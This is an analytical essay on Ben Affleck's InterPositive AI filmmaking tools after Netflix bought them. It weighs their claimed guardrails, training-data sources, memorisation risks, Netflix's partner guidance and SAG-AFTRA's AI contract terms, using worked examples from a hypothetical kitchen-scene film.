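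Many people dislike AI in films, which also gives directors a practical reason to keep quiet about using it. GamesRadar+'s *Ben Affleck used AI for "lots of things"* (2026) mentions an artist on *Resident Evil* who had to deny using AI, and describes a "witch hunt" that isn't always in good faith. But if directors who use AI won't say where, suspicion falls on the ones who don't use it.

The comparison with a magician is limited because people at a magic show know they are watching tricks, while people watching an actor's face in close-up generally assume that the actor gave that performance. They would probably care more about a generated expression than an erased wire. Affleck also wants *Animals* to serve as an example of ethical AI use, whereas a magician isn't presenting the trick as a model for the profession. The film can't be much of an example if other filmmakers don't know what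 he did, and The A.V. Club complained that he was being "really cagey" about the extent of his AI use.

The custom in visual effects is also less secretive than it sounds, because studios disclose the work without interrupting anyone's first viewing. Effects companies receive credits at the end of a film, and studios often release before-and-after videos of shots once the film has premiered.

Even before a release, a director can reveal something useful without pointing to a shot. Danny Boyle put the amount of AI in his own Netflix film at "about 30 seconds", and Andy Serkis said that AI did some of the de-ageing in *The Hunt for Gollum*, according to headlines on GamesRadar+. A two-hour film with an average shot length of five seconds has 1,440 shots. If Affleck announced that AI had removed 40 wires, relit 25 shots and generated no faces, nobody would be able to find them, but actors and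 effects artists would know much more than they do from "lots of things". (What a production has to tell Netflix or the unions under their own agreements is a separate matter.)

Other directors need to know how often the software succeeds so they can make decisions on set. If the light is fading and a close-up is still to be filmed, the director has to decide whether to pay the crew overtime or trust the software to supply the shot later. Watching finished films can't tell them the success rate. Five noticeably bad shots would mean a 50% failure rate if the software was used on ten shots, but 1% if it was used on 500. The editor may also have discarded another 200 attempts that viewers never saw.

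InterPositive and Netflix have apparently not published before-and-after footage, an error rate or an outside test of the tools. They could publish a comparison without revealing anything about *Animals*, because InterPositive's soundstage footage probably includes the same action filmed under different lighting. The company could take a clip with the lamp on the left, have the software move the light to the right, and show the result next to the real footage with the lamp there, so that anyone with a trained eye could look for mistakes. The clips would need to have been kept out of the training data.

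## Can technical obstacles be separated from creative decisions?

In Netflix's video about the sale, Affleck said colleagues are often startled and unnerved when they first see the software. According to Moltenbrey's *A trusted companion or a wolf in sheep's clothing?*, he tells them they can shoot a film together on a stage and focus on its performances and meaning. He then says he wants to remove "all the logistical, difficult, technical stuff that often gets in the way".

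Michigan Public quoted only that last sentence, next to his list of repairs, so it seems to be about wires and lamps. The mention of a stage suggests that he also means travel, weather and fading daylight. He made a similar point on Joe Rogan's podcast in January, in remarks that Siegler transcribed in *My Boy's Wicked Smart on AI*. He said actors could wear their parkas indoors and concentrate on their performances instead of freezing at the North Pole.

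Affleck has not set out the reasoning step by step, but it seems to be this:

1. Some of the work on a film only stands between an artist and a result the artist already wants.
2. Software can do that work without changing who makes the decisions.
3. InterPositive's tools do only that work.
4. The tools therefore leave creative choices intact, and they give artists more of them.

This argument is strong for the stunt in the kitchen scene. The director wants the brother to fly off his chair, and the wire is there only because the stunt isn't safe without it. If erasing the wire takes an hour instead of two days, the director loses nothing and can spend the saved time on the actors. As The Next Web put it, the tool "helps achieve a vision that already exists".

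Affleck also thinks software can't replace the person with the vision. In his written statement for Netflix, he says that judgment is what makes storytelling human, that it "takes decades to build", and that only people can have it. In 2024, he argued that art is "knowing when to stop" and that this will be very hard for AI to learn because it depends on taste, Fortune (2024) reported.

Even if he is right about judgment, people won't necessarily keep making all the decisions. If a director tosses a coin to choose between two takes, the toss determines what the audience sees, even though a coin has no taste. The artist's control depends on how much of the result they settle before the software starts and how much they can change afterwards.

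### What counts as an obstacle

Some film work fits Affleck's description exactly. Everyone on the kitchen film agrees that a wire removal succeeds if the wire is gone and the fall looks the same.

Filmmakers sometimes discover what they want because of a technical obstacle. The cinematographer Gordon Willis lit *The Godfather* so darkly that Marlon Brando's eyes barely show in some shots. According to Time (2012), he later said this came partly from a "necessity to deal with Marlon Brando in his makeup", which was heavy. Software that fixed the makeup would have removed one of his reasons for the dark lighting, though he might have chosen it anyway because he also wanted a contrast between two worlds.

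People retell this story because the film turned out so well, and they rarely mention the many cases in which bad makeup spoiled a shot. The story is therefore weak evidence that obstacles usually help, but it does show that a crew can't always tell in advance which ones will.

Walter Murch, who edited *The English Patient*, told Hullfish in an interview that a shot that was "no good" three months ago may be just right now, because the needs of the story have changed. He also warns editors against fixing too much in the first assembly, since a scene the crew shoots two weeks later may solve the problem. If the kitchen film's editor uses software to brighten a gloomy close-up in the second week, they may find in the fourth week that the film needed the contrast.

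Whether a job is technical therefore depends on what people have already decided. Moving a lamp to the sister's left is technical once the cinematographer has chosen that side, but choosing the side is creative. In 2024, Affleck described what AI would take over as "the more laborious, less creative, and more costly aspects of filmmaking", as quoted by Fortune, but these qualities often don't occur together. Tracing a sleeve through 96 frames is laborious and involves few choices, while lighting a close-up is also slow and costly but involves many.

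### Who decides when software does the work

Frank Govaere, a visual effects practitioner, rejects the idea that cleanup, relighting and compositing are less creative. In *Ben Affleck Is Right About AI. That Is the Problem*, he writes that they "can look like process from above" but are "judgment under pressure" to the people doing them. His essay is one practitioner's opinion and doesn't analyse particular shots, but the kitchen scene supports him. Whoever erases the wire has to decide how the jacket would have creased without a harness, and whoever relights the sister has to decide how dark her far cheek should be.

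Even matching two cameras takes some judgment, because someone has to decide when the skin looks right. On *Air*, Affleck used a different make of camera from the three main ones, and he said in Film and Digital Times' *Ben Affleck on AIR* (2023) that matching their colours was mainly about skin tones.

Govaere thinks the tools can save scenes and give small productions a polish that once required a studio's resources, and he doesn't argue that filmmakers should refuse them.

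The best reply to him is that directors have always delegated this judgment. In the kitchen film, an effects artist chose the creases in the jacket, and the director approved the shot or sent it back. If software produces the creases, the director can still direct the work and reject the result, so the director loses no control.

I think that reply works for the director, but it doesn't answer Govaere's point about the effects artist, who used to decide how the jacket looked and may now only check it, or have no part in the shot. Govaere asks "which artists are being freed and which artists are being renamed as drudgery". Affleck's claim that creative decisions stay "in the hands of artists" can be true of directors but false of effects artists.

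The power to reject has limits for directors too, because they can choose only from what the software offers. Take the close-up of the brother that nobody filmed, and suppose, as before, that the model has a 12% chance of making him look hurt. If the director asks for four independent versions, the chance that none of them looks hurt is

0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 × 0.88 ≈ 0.60

A director who already wants a hurt expression can ask for one, but a director who wouldn't know they wanted it until they saw it will miss it 60% of the time. That director would need about 18 versions for a 90% chance of seeing at least one.

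Describing a shot in words is not always reliable either. MovieLabs warns that AI tools interpret film terms differently, so a request for a "low angle" may produce a towering hero from one tool and something else from another. InterPositive's effort to use cinematographers' vocabulary should help, but even a precise term can leave a lot unspecified. Follows notes that camera angle, one of the features in the company's captioning patent, often changes how powerful or vulnerable a character appears. A director who asks for a slightly lower camera to show more of the ceiling may also make a character look more intimidating without meaning to.

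### Whether the tools stop at obstacles

The Ankler separates three things that people call AI: models that generate new images, production tools that clean up effects or adjust lighting, and synthetic performances. Affleck's argument works best if InterPositive makes only production tools. Wire removal is clearly a job for a production tool. A generated close-up of the brother hearing about the house would be, at least partly, a new image and a synthetic performance.

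The benefits Affleck describes also go beyond removing obstacles. In the video, he said filmmakers would be improving their "editorial process" and their "ability to mix color", TheWrap reported. Editing and colour are not obstacles to making a film, though software can help an editor or a colourist without taking decisions from either.

He also promises "more choice", as quoted by Moneywise. This fits poorly with his view that art is knowing when to stop, because someone has to look at every extra version and decide that it is worse. More options are still useful to a director who can stop, and no one has to use them.

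Govaere worries more about when people make the choice. He describes the end of a shooting day, when the light has changed and the best performance is in the take with the worst technical fault. The supervisor says the fault can probably be fixed. If the fix becomes cheap and reliable, he writes, the next production may not hesitate.

That could benefit the film by preserving its best performance. But it also moves decisions from the set, where the cinematographer and the gaffer can object, to an editing room months later, where they may not be present. If they aren't, other people make those decisions, even though nobody agreed to give up their say.

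Govaere and Affleck agree that judgment takes a long time to build. Govaere thinks people build it by struggling with flawed takes and mismatched light, so software that does this work may leave fewer people with the judgment to direct it. People may also learn faster by comparing many finished versions. Neither offers evidence on how artists learn when software does most of the repairs.

### A cup in the wrong place

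The editor uses the sister's best take even though the cup is 20 cm out of place. Murch's ranking of what matters in a cut supports that choice. The weights below are from the University of Texas' *Murch's Rule of Six*, and the examples are from the kitchen scene.

| What the cut should respect | Weight | In the kitchen scene |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 51% | The sister's guilt is convincing |
| Story | 23% | The audience understands that she has sold the house |
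| Rhythm | 10% | The cut comes at the right moment |
| Eye-trace | 7% | The audience is already looking at that part of the frame |
| Two-dimensional plane of the screen | 5% | She looks left and he looks right, so they seem to face each other |
| Three-dimensional space | 4% | The cup stays in one place |

A cut that fails only on the cup scores 96, while one that fails only on emotion scores 49. Murch told Hullfish that he had to make the numbers "jump around" so that emotion would outweigh everything else, so they are a ranking rather than measurements.

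Thelma Schoonmaker, Martin Scorsese's editor, holds much the same view. In Film Comment's *Thelma Schoonmaker*, when asked about a coffee cup that moves in *The Wolf of Wall Street*, she said the priority was "absolutely on the best take for performance". But she added, about a similar mismatch in *GoodFellas*, that one would hope to avoid such errors. A tool that corrects the cup's position would let an editor like her fix the mistake without giving up the performance. This is probably the best case for Affleck's argument, because the editor, the director and the script supervisor all want the same thing.

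The *GoodFellas* mismatch is a harder case because moving the cigar in Paul Sorvino's hand might mean moving the hand, which is part of his performance.

Some mismatches are also deliberate. In *The Wolf of Wall Street*, a briefcase suddenly appears in Leonardo DiCaprio's lap because Schoonmaker cut the moment when he reaches for it. In another scene, an FBI agent suddenly appears behind him on a boat. Schoonmaker was tempted to use footage of the agent walking over, but Scorsese wanted the shock of finding him already there, and she now thinks Scorsese was right.

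Software that compares positions between shots could flag the cup, the briefcase and the agent alike. Listing them for the editor would be useful, but repairing them all automatically would damage the film. Whether to repair each one should depend on what the editor and director intended, which the software can't determine from the recorded positions alone.

Murch has noticed that the more important of his six criteria are harder to quantify. In Web of Stories' *What matters the most in film editing?*, he says that continuity is easy to teach, so beginners tend to worry about it first and assume the emotion will take care of itself. For the same reason, continuity is probably easier to build software for. That helps Affleck's case, because the software would be strongest where the creative stakes are usually lowest. It also means a production could easily put its effort into fixing faults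 that hardly matter.

### A room that is too dark

After the first day's dailies of *The Godfather*, Paramount executives called up "screaming" that the footage was too dark to see the set or its $10,000 desk, someone who worked on the film recalled in American Cinematographer (2014). The same person said that the director, Francis Ford Coppola, never complained and always liked the lighting. Gordon Willis, the cinematographer, told Film and Digital Times that the studio's objections made even Coppola nervous, but that he did not give in. Both accounts could be true, since Coppola could have liked the lighting and still worried about the studio's reaction.

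When Affleck lists "incorrect lighting" among the problems to fix, he assumes some standard of correctness. For the sister's five o'clock close-up, the standard is the two o'clock take it has to match. For Brando's eyes, the standard was what Willis and Coppola wanted, but the studio thought people should be able to see what it had paid for.

A film-specific model might handle this better than a general one, because it would train on dailies in which dark eyes are normal. But it would still start from a base model trained on other people's footage. British Cinematographer's *Artistry and algorithms* warns of a feedback loop in which AI trained on existing work "reinforces conventional visual approaches". If someone asked the model only to improve the lighting, it might well brighten the shadows.

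A bigger change is that overruling the cinematographer would cost less. Paramount could have printed the film lighter, but that tends to turn deep shadows grey, and showing Brando's eyes clearly would have meant lighting and shooting the scene again. That expense, which Affleck wants to remove, also gave Willis and Coppola some protection. With good relighting software, an executive could have ordered a brighter version and had it the same day, and they would have had to defend the dark version against a finished alternative.

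Digital colour grading has already weakened that protection, and relighting would weaken it further. I'd say Willis and Coppola's intent should count creatively, and that the studio's "correction" would have been a different creative decision. Their contracts would determine whether they could have refused it.

### A close-up after the cinematographer has left

Months after the shoot, the director of the kitchen film decides that the sister should be larger in the frame. The cinematographer is working on another film. The crew shot the scene with a 50 mm lens, and software can crop the image to half its width, which gives the same framing as a 100 mm lens from the same position.

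The two shots won't look the same, though. Background blur grows roughly with the square of the focal length, so a 100 mm lens at the same aperture would blur the wallpaper about four times as much. Enlarging the crop only doubles the blur, which leaves the stripes behind her head sharper than in a real close-up. The software can add blur, but someone has to decide how much. If the director also lowers the virtual camera 30 cm from two metres away, it will point up at her about nine degrees more steeply, which may make her seem more powerful.

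Directors normally have a strong claim to decide the framing, and some operate a camera themselves. Affleck did on *Air*, where he said he "could just get in there" while his cinematographer, Robert Richardson, set up two other cameras. If Affleck reframed a shot from one of Richardson's cameras, he would be revising work they had made together, whereas a shot from his own camera would be his own work.

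Cinematographers' organisations want more than a courtesy consultation. IMAGO (2026), an international federation of cinematographers' societies, states that cinematographers assume "creative responsibility for the image" and notes that many countries recognise them as co-authors. Busch, the federation's legal adviser, warns in *IMAGO* that AI tools "blur the lines of authorship". The federation has an obvious interest in the question, but it describes the work accurately, since the choice of lens and light shapes what the audience feels about a face.

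People in the profession don't agree on the answer. *Artistic decisions in our profession*, from the French society of cinematographers (AFC), describes an intense debate about who decides on the image: the producers, the platform, the director, the cinematographer, or all of them through compromise. For the sister's close-up, the director's wish to go closer should probably prevail. But the cinematographer may know why the original shot was wider, for example because the light on her face looked harsh from any closer, so it is worth asking before using the software.

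### Three meanings of "creative intent"

Affleck's written statement says that InterPositive built in restraints to "protect creative intent", but it doesn't specify whose.

Creative intent could simply mean what the director wants. Everyone would then know whom to ask, and the definition suits jobs like removing the wire. But a director may have no view about the creases in a jacket, and may not know what they want from a scene until an actor does something unexpected.

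It could also mean the result that several crafts reach together. Affleck calls filmmaking an intensely collaborative art form, according to No Film School's *Ben Affleck Explains Why It's So Hard to Make a Good Movie*. In the boat scene, for example, Kyle Chandler improvised a line, DiCaprio reacted to it, and Schoonmaker and Scorsese worked out how to cut the scene. None of them had planned the finished scene, so software could not have protected it by following anyone's original instructions. But no one person can speak for a shared result. When Schoonmaker and Scorsese seriously disagree, she shows him what he asked for, then other options, and they decide together, as NAB Amplify reported.

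The third possible meaning is what a model infers from the footage. Netflix's announcement describes InterPositive's first model as trained to understand "visual logic" while "preserving cinematic rules". *Autoregressive Modeling of Film with Applications in Video Montage* (Sandoval-Castañeda, Caba Heilbron et al., 2026) applies this idea to editing. It presents FilmGPT, a system trained on a large corpus of movies to learn the "grammar" of film without hand-written rules. FilmGPT turns raw footage into coherent sequences without generating new frames.

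FilmGPT shows that the amount of generated imagery is a poor measure of creative control. Erasing a wire creates new pixels but may involve almost no creative choice, while the timing of a cut from a sister to her brother can determine which of them the scene focuses on without creating any.

A model's inference is a prediction, which may not match anything a person intended. Given the footage of the agent crossing the boat, it was reasonable to expect the film to show him crossing, but Scorsese shocked viewers by leaving that out. Affleck similarly complained on Rogan's podcast that AI writing "goes to the mean, to the average". He was talking about chatbots, but the same risk applies to a model that completes a shot with whatever is most typical. Training on a film's dailies makes the prediction more specific to that film, which may make it a useful suggestion.

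The three meanings can lead to different decisions about the same shot.

| Shot | What the director wants | What the crafts made together | What a model might infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sister's best take | Keep the take and move the cup | The same, if the performance doesn't change | Put the cup where it is in most takes |
| *The Godfather*'s study | Keep it dark, as Coppola did | Keep it dark, as Willis and Coppola agreed | Dark if the study's dailies have most influence, brighter if other films do |
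| The reframed close-up | Go closer | Go closer after talking to the cinematographer | Match the film's other close-ups |

If a guardrail in the software protected only the director's wishes, a nervous director could brighten the scene in the study without consulting anyone. To protect the work the crew made together, the guardrail would also have to require the cinematographer's agreement.

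## The guardrails InterPositive says it built in

In his statement for Netflix's March announcement, Affleck says, "We also built in restraints to protect creative intent." He says the tools are "designed for responsible exploration" and leave creative decisions with artists. He doesn't list the restraints, and neither he nor Netflix appears to have published a list since. The A.V. Club still quoted the March statement when it described his ethical rules for AI in October.

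TheWrap's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck’s AI Production Startup* quotes Elizabeth Stone, Netflix's chief product and technology officer, praising the "care and even constraints" in the InterPositive team's thinking about the jobs the tools had to do. In October, Affleck told GQ that he had trained models for "discrete tasks", according to Europa Press. The main restraint could therefore be a short menu, with controls for erasing a wire or changing the light but no box for requesting a new scene. That would be easy to build and would prevent a good deal of misuse, although a menu that includes "get a shot you missed" still allows a lot.

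Netflix also owns the code now and can change it. Stone said in March that the tools were not yet ready for every production, so engineers have probably changed them since.

Public statements suggest four more specific guardrails. Nobody outside the company seems to have published a test of any of them.

| Guardrail | Source | What it would prevent |
|---|---|---|
| The models focus on techniques "rather than performances" | Affleck's written statement | Software acting in an actor's place |
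| A film must be shot before its model can exist | Affleck in Netflix's video | Making a film without a shoot |
| Each production keeps its footage and what the model learned from it | An inference from Affleck's remark that filmmakers control their model | One film's faces or look turning up in another |
| Artists make the final decision | Affleck's written statement and Netflix executives | Changes that no artist approved |

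### Techniques "rather than performances"

The captioning patent is the best support for this guardrail. The six features Follows found in it, such as focal length and camera angle, describe how a crew filmed a shot, not what the actors did. He thinks the patent supports InterPositive's claim that it wants to enhance filmmaking, and that few filmmakers would object to software that labels footage.

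He is probably right about the captioner, but the video model trains on pictures as well as captions. In a close-up, a face 1,250 pixels tall and 900 wide covers about a tenth of a 4K frame. If training weights every part of the frame equally, about a tenth of what the model learns from in that frame is the actor's face, even when the caption mentions only the lens. A film-specific model therefore can't avoid learning from performances.

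Developers could exclude faces from the training error:

error = average of m × (estimated noise − real noise)²

Here m is 0 on a face and 1 everywhere else. The model would then not be trained directly to reproduce the sister's face from the dailies, but it would also be worse at relighting her, which is one of the jobs Affleck advertises.

Checking the results would be more practical. Software could mark the corners of the mouth, the eyelids and the pupils before and after a repair, and reject the repair if any point moved more than two pixels. That would catch a five-degree turn of the brother's eyes in a close-up but miss it in the wide shot, though few viewers would notice it at that size.

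This check would miss relighting that makes a face look harsher without moving any of those points. It also wouldn't work for a close-up that nobody filmed, because there is no original to compare it with. The software would need a different rule for those shots, such as blocking any generated face more than 200 pixels tall. That would rule out the brother's missing reaction but still allow a close shot of his cup. An outside tester could learn a lot by requesting the reaction shot and seeing whether the tools generate it.

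"Performances" may also mean only those of the main cast, though an extra who flinches when a character falls off his chair is performing too. According to Beverly Boy, the patent filings list background actors among the people AI could replace or reduce.

### Whose work the base model learned from

InterPositive said in March that it had used no public or copy-protected material to train its model, TheWrap reported. Affleck later said he wouldn't use anything that had learned from copyrighted work. Both statements are hard to reconcile with an open base model.

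Both statements could be true if the base model's developer used only material it owned or work no longer in copyright. Otherwise, the company's statement can be true only of the training it did itself, and Affleck's would be wrong. He has apparently not named the base model. TheWrap reported in March that InterPositive's model trains "solely" on one production's dailies, but that must describe only the last stage of training, since the same article mentions the soundstage.

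Developers of open models may still keep their training data secret, and those who describe it often leave out where it came from. In *CogVideoX*, Yang, Teng and colleagues (2024) report training an open video model on two billion images and about 35 million clips averaging six seconds each. The images came from LAION-5B and COYO-700M, which index pictures on the web, but the researchers don't identify the sources of the clips. *Wan* (2025), Alibaba's report on its open video models, describes a mixture of internal copyrighted material and publicly accessible data. Publicly accessible data can include film trailers on video sites, whose makers may not have agreed to their use.

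There is no evidence that InterPositive used either model. According to TheWrap, its chief creative technologist, Joe Penna, previously worked at Stability AI, the company behind the open image model Stable Diffusion. That may help explain why InterPositive started with an open model, but it doesn't show which one.

InterPositive also had a practical reason not to start from scratch. The CogVideoX clips add up to about 58,000 hours. If Affleck's crew filmed on 170 days over eight months, with ten cameras each recording two hours a day, they would have 3,400 hours, much of it showing the same stage. (The eight months are Affleck's figure, and the other filming figures are invented.) That much footage is plenty to teach a model what happens when a lamp moves, but not what dogs, rain and crowds look like.

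Training on owned footage afterwards doesn't remove what the base model learned:

film-specific model = base weights + changes from the soundstage + changes from the dailies

Even full retraining, which changes the base weights themselves, usually keeps much of what they encode.

Filming on a soundstage resolves the worry that InterPositive might copy other directors' films into its own dataset. The company can also fairly argue that a film-specific model is more likely to imitate its own film than someone else's. But many artists object that developers trained models on their work without asking or paying them. If the base model's developer did this, InterPositive benefits from it, however carefully it filmed the rest of the training data. Affleck could largely settle the question by naming the base model and choosing one with documented licences for its data.

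### The film before the model

Moltenbrey reports from Netflix's video that filmmakers must shoot footage first. This requirement is partly a technical limit, because a model can't reproduce the wallpaper in a particular kitchen without pictures of it.

A model can still generate a kitchen that no one filmed. The base model could presumably do this before InterPositive filmed anything, and training on the soundstage footage should have made its camera work and lighting more convincing. To stop someone from making a film from generated scenes, the software would have to require a film-specific model to run, and enough real footage to build that model.

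The software could enforce this by requiring original camera files, with their time codes and lens records, and comparing them with the script supervisor's list of takes. Some cameras can also sign files cryptographically, which helps show that nobody has altered them since. Without such checks, a producer could generate a few hours of video, label it "dailies" and train the model on it.

It is harder to say how much filming is enough. TheWrap reported that the tools work during both production and post-production, so a model may be ready before the shoot ends. Suppose the kitchen film has a 40-day schedule and its model works well after 15 days. The producers could drop some of the remaining 25 days and use the software to make the missing shots. They would have shot footage before building the model, as Affleck described, but the model would still replace part of the shoot.

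A series creates a similar gap. The dailies from its first season show the cast, the sets and the lighting, so a model built from them could exist before anyone films the second season. Netflix could close the gap by only allowing the software to alter or extend scenes the crew has already filmed, but it has not announced such a rule.

### Who keeps the footage and the weights

Affleck said in the video that filmmakers control the model they build, Moltenbrey reported. Stone told TheWrap that filmmakers can refine shots "using their own production's data". Neither seems to have promised publicly that a film's model will stay separate from other models or be deleted when the film is finished, which makes filmmakers' control of the model the least well-documented of the four guardrails. Netflix may also own the film, so depending on the contracts, a promise that the production keeps its footage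 could mean that Netflix keeps it.

Keeping the models separate would not be difficult. If the kitchen film's model is a small file of corrections, the software can encrypt it, load it only for that film and record who opens it. Netflix could also delete the file when the film is finished, though that would not help if someone had already used the dailies to train another model.

But Netflix has a reason to use the dailies more widely. TheWrap reported that Netflix was looking for interested productions to help refine and scale the model, and Stone said the productions' work would help Netflix "continue to improve it". This could be harmless if, for example, engineers noticed that wires over hair caused trouble and then filmed more hair on the soundstage. It could also mean training a shared model on the productions' own footage. The feedback step in the rejected patent application is closer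 to the second possibility, and Prosecution Insights shows that this step is in all three independent claims, which define the invention at its broadest.

If a shared model did learn from the kitchen film, it might pick up only general patterns, such as how cloth folds when someone falls, or it might memorise particular shots and reproduce them for someone else.

Video models can reproduce their training footage. *Investigating Memorization in Video Diffusion Models* (2024) used prompts that were especially likely to trigger copying, and recovered training videos from every open video model it tested. It measured the copying of content and motion separately. Copied motion matters for actors because a model could give an actor's way of flinching to another man without reproducing the actor's face. Because of how the prompts were chosen, the results show that copying is possible but not how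 often it would happen in ordinary use.

A small dataset makes copying more likely. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin et al., 2025) found that the number of training pictures hardly affects how soon an image model makes good new pictures, but the time before it starts copying the training pictures grows in proportion to that number. Suppose a model makes good pictures after 1,000 training steps and starts copying after 20,000. With a tenth of the data, it would still make good pictures after about 1,000 steps but would start copying after about 2,000, so the developers would have much less time to stop training.

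Those experiments trained image models from scratch, so the exact relationship may not hold for fine-tuning a video model. But InterPositive's preference for small datasets, which helps it avoid using other people's films, probably makes its models more likely to memorise the footage they are trained on.

The 84 MB file of corrections in the earlier example has about 16 bytes for each of the 5.2 million frames in the dailies, far too little to store them all. But if a compressed frame takes 100 KB, the same space could hold 840 frames, and possibly more because the base model already contains information about what faces look like. A leaked file might therefore reveal a few often-repeated shots, but not the whole film.

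An outside tester could check the separation between productions fairly easily. The crew could film a card with a random six-digit number and put that footage in the dailies, with a caption describing the card. If another production's model produced the same number when prompted with the caption, it had almost certainly been trained on the footage, because the chance of guessing the number is one in a million. A wrong number would be weaker evidence that the footage had stayed separate, since the model could have learned from it without memorising the card.

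The tester should also try to extract shots from the kitchen film's own model. If that works easily, Netflix should protect the model file as carefully as it protects the unreleased footage.

### The last word

In Netflix's announcement, chief content officer Bela Bajaria says the company wants artists to have "the power to decide how their films and shows are made". Stone told TheWrap that the work would be "creator-led, not Netflix-led" and that Netflix wouldn't require productions to use the tools. That assurance covers whether a production uses the tools at all, but someone still has to decide on each shot.

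Software could help by never overwriting the camera's original file and saving every change as a separate version, so anyone who regretted a change could go back to the original. It could also keep each change out of the cut until a named person approves it. Moving the cup might need only the editor's approval, while relighting the sister might need the director's and the cinematographer's.

Approval can become a formality if there are too many changes. If the software proposes 400 small repairs in a film and the director has two hours to review them, each repair gets 18 seconds, and watching a five-second shot before and after takes ten. It would be better to approve the wire removals as a group and spend the time on changes to faces.

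The software also can't verify that the person approving a change has the right to approve it. It can check a password, but if Netflix gives an executive permission to approve relighting, the software will accept the executive's approval. An auditor could compare the approval records with the finished film to see whether anyone had skipped a step, but the contracts would still have to specify whose approval was needed.

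Other studios make similar promises. Axios' *Hollywood reframes AI as infrastructure, not replacement* (2026) reported that Albert Cheng, who runs AI Studios at Amazon MGM Studios, favours a "creator in the loop" approach in which people still make the decisions. One of his reasons is copyright, which he said requires "human inputs". US law requires a human author, so studios have a commercial reason to keep people involved even if they care little about artists. But an executive can also be that human author, so copyright gives a studio little reason to prefer the director's choice to its own.

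### Preset styles and a phone app

Before the sale, Affleck had already said he aimed to protect filmmakers. His 2024 patent application says the technology should help the creative process "without supplanting the creative vision" of human filmmakers, according to The A.V. Club. It also discusses recruiting "ambassadors" to make directors more comfortable with AI. The promise to protect artists was therefore also useful for selling the tools, though Affleck could still have meant it.

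The preset styles and the phone app in the filings fit the guardrails less well. Besides the mob-movie filter, Beverly Boy lists "WW2 epic action movie" and "Sci-Fi fantasy 90's tech paranoia thriller".

The app would meet the requirement to film something first, since it starts with a home video. The user would also have the final decision, at least over whether to keep the result. But one tap could change the lighting, colour and apparent lens together, and the user may not know that these are separate choices a cinematographer might spend days on.

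A filter for 1970s mob movies would probably darken the actors' eyes, as Gordon Willis did in *The Godfather*. The model could have learned that look from the films, or from an imitation InterPositive filmed on the soundstage. Filming an imitation would fit better with Affleck's promise to avoid other people's work, and US copyright doesn't protect a general style. But a cinematographer whose look had become a filter might see little difference between the two methods.

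According to Ansari's *What Exactly Is InterPositive?*, the filings also described licensing the technology to various partners, but Netflix is keeping the tools for its own creative partners for now.

The app is poor evidence of Netflix's plans, since patent applicants often claim more than they build. But it suggests that Affleck's team thought the same methods could work for someone with no script, crew or cinematographer. If so, most of the guardrails are choices about how to offer the technology, and Netflix could change them without inventing anything.

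## Netflix's rules and the union contracts

Netflix can change its software at any time but can't change a union contract on its own. The industry's agreements with actors, directors and writers run until 2030, and a union can take a producer to arbitration for breaking one. Netflix has also published rules on generative AI for the companies that make its films and series. These rules go further than the contracts in places, but Netflix interprets them and can grant exceptions.

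### What Netflix asks of its production partners

Netflix published its guidance, *Using Generative AI in Content Production*, in 2025, before it bought InterPositive. The guidance sets five conditions, which the programmer Willison (2025) quoted that November:

1. The output doesn't copy identifiable features of material the production doesn't own, or infringe copyright.
2. The tools don't "store, reuse, or train on" the production's data.
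3. Where possible, the tools run in a secure business environment.
4. The generated material is temporary and won't be in the finished film.
5. Nobody uses AI to replace performances, generate new ones or do union-covered work without consent.

A production that answers "no" or "unsure" to any of these has to ask its contact at Netflix, and may need written approval. Mood boards, concept sketches and incidental posters need little oversight, according to Cartoon Brew. Netflix always requires written approval for altering an actor's voice or likeness, creating main characters, or putting AI-generated material in the finished film. Marketing Mind adds that even a background prop may need a review if it contributes to the story, and that confidential production data may go only into secure tools that don't capture or train on it.

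A production that uses InterPositive's tools can't meet the second condition, because the film-specific model trains on the dailies. It can't meet the fourth either, because the repaired shots go into the finished film. Even erasing a stunt wire would therefore need Netflix's approval. ETCentric's *Netflix Publishes Partner Guidelines for GenAI Production Use* put the training rule more strongly, calling training on material destined for Netflix "off-limits".

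Netflix probably wrote that rule to keep outside AI companies from training models on its unreleased films. That concern doesn't apply to software Netflix owns, though a cinematographer might still object to a shared model being trained on their work.

The guidance is for filmmakers, production partners and vendors, according to Knobbe Martens' *Mark Lezama Discusses Netflix's AI Content Policy with World Trademark Review*. Nothing in the published accounts extends it to Netflix's own tools or engineers. A partner that uses InterPositive's software should still have to ask permission, but it would be asking Netflix, which owns the software. Netflix may have revised the wording since it bought InterPositive.

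Lezama, a copyright lawyer, thinks the guidance will work only if partners comply. An actor or cinematographer generally couldn't enforce it unless its terms were in a contract.

### What actors can refuse

SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union, has the most detailed AI terms. Over 91% of voting members approved its four-year contract in June 2026, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers* (2026) put turnout at about 19%, so roughly 17% of eligible members voted for the contract.

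Much of the contract's AI section concerns digital replicas, which SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024) defines as digitally created copies of an actor's voice or likeness. According to SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Principal Basics* (2024), the employer owns a replica made for a film but can't use it without the actor's consent and, in most cases, further payment. Actors can withhold consent, but SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) warns that the producer may then refuse to hire them.

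The 2026 contract makes clear that these protections also cover a replica built from a film's ordinary footage, without a scan, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). A film-specific InterPositive model could make such a replica from the dailies. If the software generates the brother's missing close-up, the producer must still follow the rules even though nobody scanned the actor.

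It is less clear whether the model itself counts as a replica before it generates anything. If it does, the producer has to give access only to people with a legitimate business need and make reasonable efforts to prevent copying. If only the finished images count, those duties wouldn't cover the model, even though it can produce more of them. The contract's limits on biometric data don't cover it either, since they apply to fingerprints, palm prints and iris scans but not to faces.

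An exception lets producers use a replica to alter a performance without asking the actor again, provided the change doesn't go beyond how the work was "scripted, performed and/or recorded". Under the new contract, "scripted" means a script the actor had received by the last day they performed the scene. If the actress playing the sister finishes the scene on 10 September and the producers add "she clenches her fists" on 2 October, the addition doesn't count as scripted.

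That still leaves room for argument about the brother's close-up. Suppose the script he received includes the words "He is hurt", but he played the moment calmly. The producers could argue that a generated look of hurt is within the script. He could reply that the software has created a new performance, and an arbitrator might have to decide.

Separate rules apply to a "synthetic", an AI-generated figure that passes for a real performer but isn't recognisable as any particular one. A producer who wants to use one must notify the union and bargain with it. Producers also agree that they don't intend to put a synthetic in a role a human would otherwise play unless it brings "significant additional value", even compared with a replica of a real actor. If a producer breaks these terms, the union can seek damages in arbitration, and the amount isn't limited to what an actor would have earned.

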